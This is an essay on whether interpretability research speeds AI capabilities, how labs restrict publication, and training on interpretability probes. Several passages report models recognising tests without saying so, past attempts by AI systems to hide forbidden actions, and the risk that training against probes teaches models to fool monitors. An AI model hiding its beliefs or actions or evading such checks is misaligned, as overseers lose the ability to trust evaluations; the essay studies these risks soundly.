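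Research on attention sinks has also affected recent models. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when they are unimportant. A head's attention across tokens must add up to 1, so it has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues showed that a model that retains only recent text can keep working on very long inputs if it also retains those first tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, give each head a learned setting that allows it to attend to nothing, and Qwen3-Next has a gate on its attention output that helps prevent sinks.

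Whether the work of Xiao and colleagues counts against Chan depends on the definition of interpretability. They looked at where the model's attention went and worked out why, but they didn't reconstruct a circuit the way Nanda, Chan and colleagues did for modular addition.

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses the broad meaning. Potts works on interpretability at Stanford and wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models such as H3 and Based. His other examples include a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to build a better classifier, and extra "register" tokens that improved image transformers. He also credits careful study of transformers with better ways of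 representing token positions, which helped make very long inputs possible.

Chan's side had accepted that improved position information was one of the few additions that lasted, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call such work interpretability. Potts counts even informal analysis, and says that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave. By that definition, interpretability has plainly made AI more capable, but the definition also covers a lot of ordinary machine learning research that nobody in the 2023 argument proposed to keep secret. Induction heads are still the strongest case that mechanistic interpretability in particular has made AI more capable.

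Potts would like more such cases, and advises the field to win over sceptics by improving models and to rely less on AI safety as its purpose. Potts thinks researchers should aim for the improvements in capability that Hobbhahn and Chan feared as a side effect.

### The safety record

Potts was much less impressed by the record on safety, and wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story there. Potts's example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knew, people found the problem by looking at the model's behaviour, OpenAI fixed it through training and changes to the model's standing instructions, and interpretability played no part in either.

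Some leading researchers had also lost confidence in the field's original goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview, said that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had come to think the most ambitious version was "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

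In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced the change. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In a safety test, Anthropic's researchers used steering, the general technique behind activation addition, to suppress the internal signs of this awareness and see whether the model then behaved worse. Two years earlier, in 2023, activation addition was the one alignment method that the commenter had credited to interpretability.

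A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted how people would use mechanics before he developed the theory. If that is true of interpretability, choosing projects by their expected use may exclude the most valuable ones. It would also make Hobbhahn and Chan's advice harder to follow, because a researcher who can't foresee a discovery's benefits probably can't foresee its dangers either.

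Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now gives more priority to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what a monitor needs to see may be inside the network. Anthropic also needs to explain past misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

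*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of a model learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is closer to the success story Potts was looking for, since the model's output would not have revealed the belief.

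The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards an accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. A critic of DeepMind's approach points out in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that the describing model can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, but a monitor that has to react while a model is working has less time for such checks. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

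Simpler tools have also had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which don't require anyone to understand the network. The neurons were more useful for checking "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss.

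### What the two records imply about proportionality

Hobbhahn and Chan's claim that interpretability helps capabilities in proportion to how much it helps alignment was almost impossible to test in 2023. By late 2026 interpretability had become useful for safety audits and monitoring, so if they were right, its usefulness for capabilities should have increased by a similar amount.

The published cases don't fit a fixed ratio of capability gains to safety gains well. Induction heads were a general discovery about transformers, and their clearest practical use was in designing new models such as H3. The later safety tools mostly have narrower uses, such as detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested, and none has a documented effect on model design comparable to H3. Hobbhahn and Chan rank foundational insights as riskier than detection methods, which fits these cases better.

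The published cases could be misleading, though. AI companies have good reasons to announce that a tool makes their models safer and to keep quiet if it also helps them train better ones. A tool that helps researchers find out why a model deceived someone might also help them find out why it keeps making mistakes in code, and so speed up the cycle of training and testing. Goodfire already uses interpretability in training. If this becomes common, the capabilities gains may come from many small corrections that no paper credits to interpretability, which would be much harder to count than a new design like H3.

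## How interpretability researchers have published since 2023

By July 2023 Hobbhahn was running Apollo Research and could put the post's advice into practice. He and a colleague, Dan Braun, drafted a policy that committed the organisation to differential publishing, for much the same reasons as the post gave (Apollo Research, 2023). Apollo also hoped that AI companies would use its tools to make their models safer, and worried that bad actors might exploit its research on dangerous capabilities.

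### Two policies for holding research back

Apollo labels every project public, private or secret. Anyone may see public work, all employees and some outsiders may see private work, and only selected individuals may see secret work. New projects start as secret, and anyone who wants to share one more widely has to justify it. The director decides after consulting the people who proposed the project and sometimes a member of the security team. Apollo also promised to actively try to publish whatever it considered safe.

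Hobbhahn and Chan did not say who should decide when a result can be shared beyond a small group. Apollo gave that decision to one person, who is also responsible for the organisation's reputation and income, though it said it might later give trusted outsiders a say. Apollo set no deadline for releasing anything.

Conjecture, another AI safety company, had already published a stricter policy with the same three labels. It justified the strictness by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. This falls to 21% if each person has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture therefore doesn't share secrets with the whole company, and keeps a written list of the people who know each one.

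Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, but employees mustn't even reveal that the company is interested in a known technique for training networks faster. Anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky for this role. Outside reviewers make it harder for a company to release something risky for the publicity, but they also give more people the power to block something harmless.

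In November 2025, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* confirmed that new projects still start at the highest level of secrecy and added that Apollo removes sensitive information from its publications. So at least one organisation has followed the post's advice for more than two years. But neither document gives the number of projects that stayed secret or for how long, so it is hard to judge whether the policy prevented any harm or mainly delayed useful work.

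### What the field made public

Most well-known interpretability groups published a great deal. In 2024 Anthropic described how it found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In March 2025 it published methods for tracing how features combine into circuits, and two months later it released software that lets anyone do this with openly available models.

OpenAI also published code for finding features in June 2024, along with tools already trained on its old model GPT-2. The following month Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 such tools for its open Gemma 2 models, followed by a second version for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Training these tools takes a lot of computing power, so the releases let outsiders do research they might not have been able to afford.

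The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, and NeurIPS, another leading conference, hosted one in December 2025. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like a pretext.

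Researchers at competing companies wrote papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the January 2025 review, had about 30 authors, including Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq, who had all contributed answers to the 2023 post. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al.), an August 2025 survey of research on circuits, had 18 authors, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath, a co-founder and chief scientist of Goodfire.

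By mid-June 2026, Goodfire's research page listed 36 items: two from 2024, 16 from 2025 and 18 from 2026, one of them a summary of another. Bushnaq is the first author of two of the papers. In 2023 he wanted organisations to prepare for confidential sharing, but he expected interpretability to become dangerous only once it was much better, so publishing in the meantime was consistent with his view.

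### Publication rules at the large companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

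The transformer paper is the kind of rare, hugely influential publication that worried Hobbhahn and Chan, but the reported motive for DeepMind's new rules was competition. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back research that made Google's models look weak or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety concerns would give DeepMind little reason to hide a model's poor performance. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that under the new process researchers learned early on what they could publish.

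DeepMind doesn't appear to have said whether the rules cover interpretability. Its interpretability team kept publishing. Nanda explained the team's change of strategy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* in December 2025, and Engels and other team members released another paper in June 2026. The rules may still have delayed or removed some of the team's results. An interpretability paper that exposed a flaw in Gemini, Google's main commercial model, would resemble the research that DeepMind reportedly held back.

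Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators publish, because of concerns about trade secrets. The report is about testing models, not interpretability, but outsiders also need a company's permission to study the inside of its private models. In its 2023 policy, Apollo already assumed that everyone involved in such work would sign a non-disclosure agreement.

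Goodfire has been more explicit about what it withholds. In a March 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath said the company was keeping back some of its research on training, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. The safety concern was that a line of research might turn out to be dangerous only at the last step, when the company could no longer take back any earlier steps it had published. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise pointed out that nobody can take back an individual result once it is public.

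Nobody outside Goodfire can tell how much each motive matters, or how much research there is to withhold. Lists of papers omit unpublished work, so they show that a lot of interpretability research is public, but not what share is public or whether the unpublished research is unusually useful for capabilities.

### Who benefits from interpretability

Individual researchers still have the career reasons to publish that Hobbhahn and Chan listed. Companies also benefit, since good papers attract good applicants. In his essay, Amodei urges academics to take up interpretability, much of which doesn't need enormous computing power, and invites readers to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He also writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in business, especially with customers who need explanations, such as mortgage lenders, who may be legally required to explain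 their decisions.

Commenters under the 2023 post argued about whether commercial motives shape the research. One noted that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability work, hadn't promised to avoid advancing capabilities. This commenter expected Anthropic's interpretability team to face pressure to help the rest of the company, and said that people who claim a team has completely different goals from its employer are usually wrong. Another thought the team probably had almost full control over its research, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture.

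The sceptic then described the pressure more modestly, saying that people want to impress their colleagues, and that colleagues at an AI company are most excited by work that makes models more useful. Another commenter suggested that the researchers would love to make networks much easier to understand without making them smarter, but that Anthropic's leaders also had a possible capabilities edge in mind when they funded the work. By this point the commenters mostly disagreed about how strong the pressure was.

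They also disagreed about whether the research of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who pioneered the field, made people better machine learning engineers. One would have bet at even odds that good engineers, if surveyed, wouldn't rank any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten most useful things to read. The other would have taken the opposite side only at two to one.

Later events haven't settled the wider dispute. Amodei's reference to a "unique advantage" confirms that Anthropic expects to make money from interpretability, but his example is about explaining decisions, which doesn't require a stronger model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would give more priority to work with quick practical benefits. The sceptic might have predicted this, but the benefits Lindsey described were for safety.

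The LessWrong user plex extended the suspicion to the whole field in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024). Plex was surprised that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could still see their work as a great scientific project. Plex suggests that interpretability researchers likewise believe they are making AI safe, while AI companies value their work because looking inside a network helps engineers find inefficiencies and judge possible improvements. Plex advises them to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine it doing good.

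The analogy explains why companies might fund interpretability even if it did little for safety, but it isn't evidence that this is why they fund it. Commenters suggested more ordinary explanations for the field's popularity: it prepares people for normal machine learning jobs, and AI companies find it easy to evaluate because it is close to what they already do. Plex acknowledged these explanations in a later review, but still mostly stood by the claim that interpretability could do a lot for capabilities and wasn't enough to make AI safe.

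By 2026 investors saw interpretability as valuable. In February, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of its business has little to do with making chatbots more capable. For example, the company studied a biological model to find new signs of Alzheimer's disease, and it sells tools that monitor models as they run. But Goodfire also helps customers change how their models behave, and it said it was putting more effort into training.

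### Training on interpretability tools

Hobbhahn and Chan considered leaking the alignment test set a minor risk compared with advancing capabilities. That risk became a more practical question when Goodfire began using interpretability in training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath proposes steering a model during training instead of only testing it afterwards, which the company calls intentional design.

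Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the weights that would make the model better at reproducing that example. Interpretability tools can divide these changes into parts and label them. McGrath's example is a text containing basic maths in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would teach the model both the maths and the pirate talk, whereas intentional design would keep only the maths. A language model following written instructions could make this choice for every example. McGrath says that simply deleting the unwanted part of the gradient fails and that better methods exist, but doesn't explain Goodfire's own.

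Goodfire's first demonstration was simpler. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to make fewer false statements, known as hallucinations. They used probes, which read a network's internal activity:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If a claim looks false, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
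3. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for good ones.

The probes had been trained on the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims on the web. Using Gemini itself for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections fixing individual errors. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the improvement didn't require training on the probes.

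The result is still a good example of an interpretability tool making it faster or cheaper to improve a model, which Hobbhahn and Chan could only describe as a possibility in 2023. More accurate answers are useful for both safety and capabilities. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become more reluctant to make claims.

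In the 2025 essay, Amodei had warned against using interpretability this way. He wants it to serve as a held-out test, one that developers keep out of training so that passing it is still evidence about the model. Training can reward a model for merely appearing well behaved, so an independent look at its internals is valuable. Amodei thinks developers should be very hesitant to train their production models on interpretability results. He also thinks they shouldn't consult the results too often while adjusting a single training run, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test.

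Training on a detector is a different problem from publishing it. A developer can spoil a detector by training on it even if it is secret. A published detector remains a good test for any model whose developers leave it out of training. Secrecy still helps against developers who can't be trusted to leave it out, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests in reserve, but it doesn't protect a company's tests from its own engineers.

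A LessWrong question, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, stated the objection to Goodfire that optimising a model against an interpretability technique eventually makes the technique worse. One commenter wondered whether choosing between parts of a gradient avoids this problem, since it doesn't just penalise the model for bad thoughts. Someone replied that this would only work if people could correctly interpret every part, and that they can't. Another commenter was more hopeful because human compassion seems to work in a similar way. People feel rewarded when they merely believe a distant friend is happy, and this doesn't make their compassion fade with age.

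Goodfire's best evidence is that its probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the model. They conclude that learning to be accurate was easier for the model than learning to fool the probes, but accept that this might change with more training.

Hallucinations are also unusually easy to check. If the probes had stopped working, Gemini could have revealed this by looking up the claims, but whether a model is being deceptive can't be looked up. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the podcast interview that he wouldn't currently recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive. McGrath wouldn't yet use them on one of the most advanced models, because that might disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test.

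In the longer term, McGrath proposes training with some tools and testing with others. Training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, while a thorough test before release can be slow and use more. The tests would remain an independent check if the two sets of tools were different enough. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so damage to one might affect the others.

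Nanda has also defended research on training with model internals. All training uses an imperfect measure of what people want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why measures based on a model's internals should be worse than those based on its behaviour. Experiments can test whether they are. Nanda also thinks it is still unclear whether interpretability is useful as a test, since Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models. A critic replied that AI companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, and called this an "inverted burden of proof". At Apollo, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the person who wants to share a project.

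Some critics still expected Goodfire to sell such training to frontier companies, since they couldn't see how else it would justify its valuation. In a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, Goodfire's side replied that good techniques would probably require major changes to a customer's training system, so Goodfire couldn't easily make such a deal without revealing its methods, and the customer could then do without Goodfire. A critic thought that rewarding a model according to probes would be much simpler to add, and someone in a separate discussion estimated that it would take a few days at most. If they are right, a frontier company could try it without buying anything from Goodfire, because Prasad and colleagues have published the method in detail.
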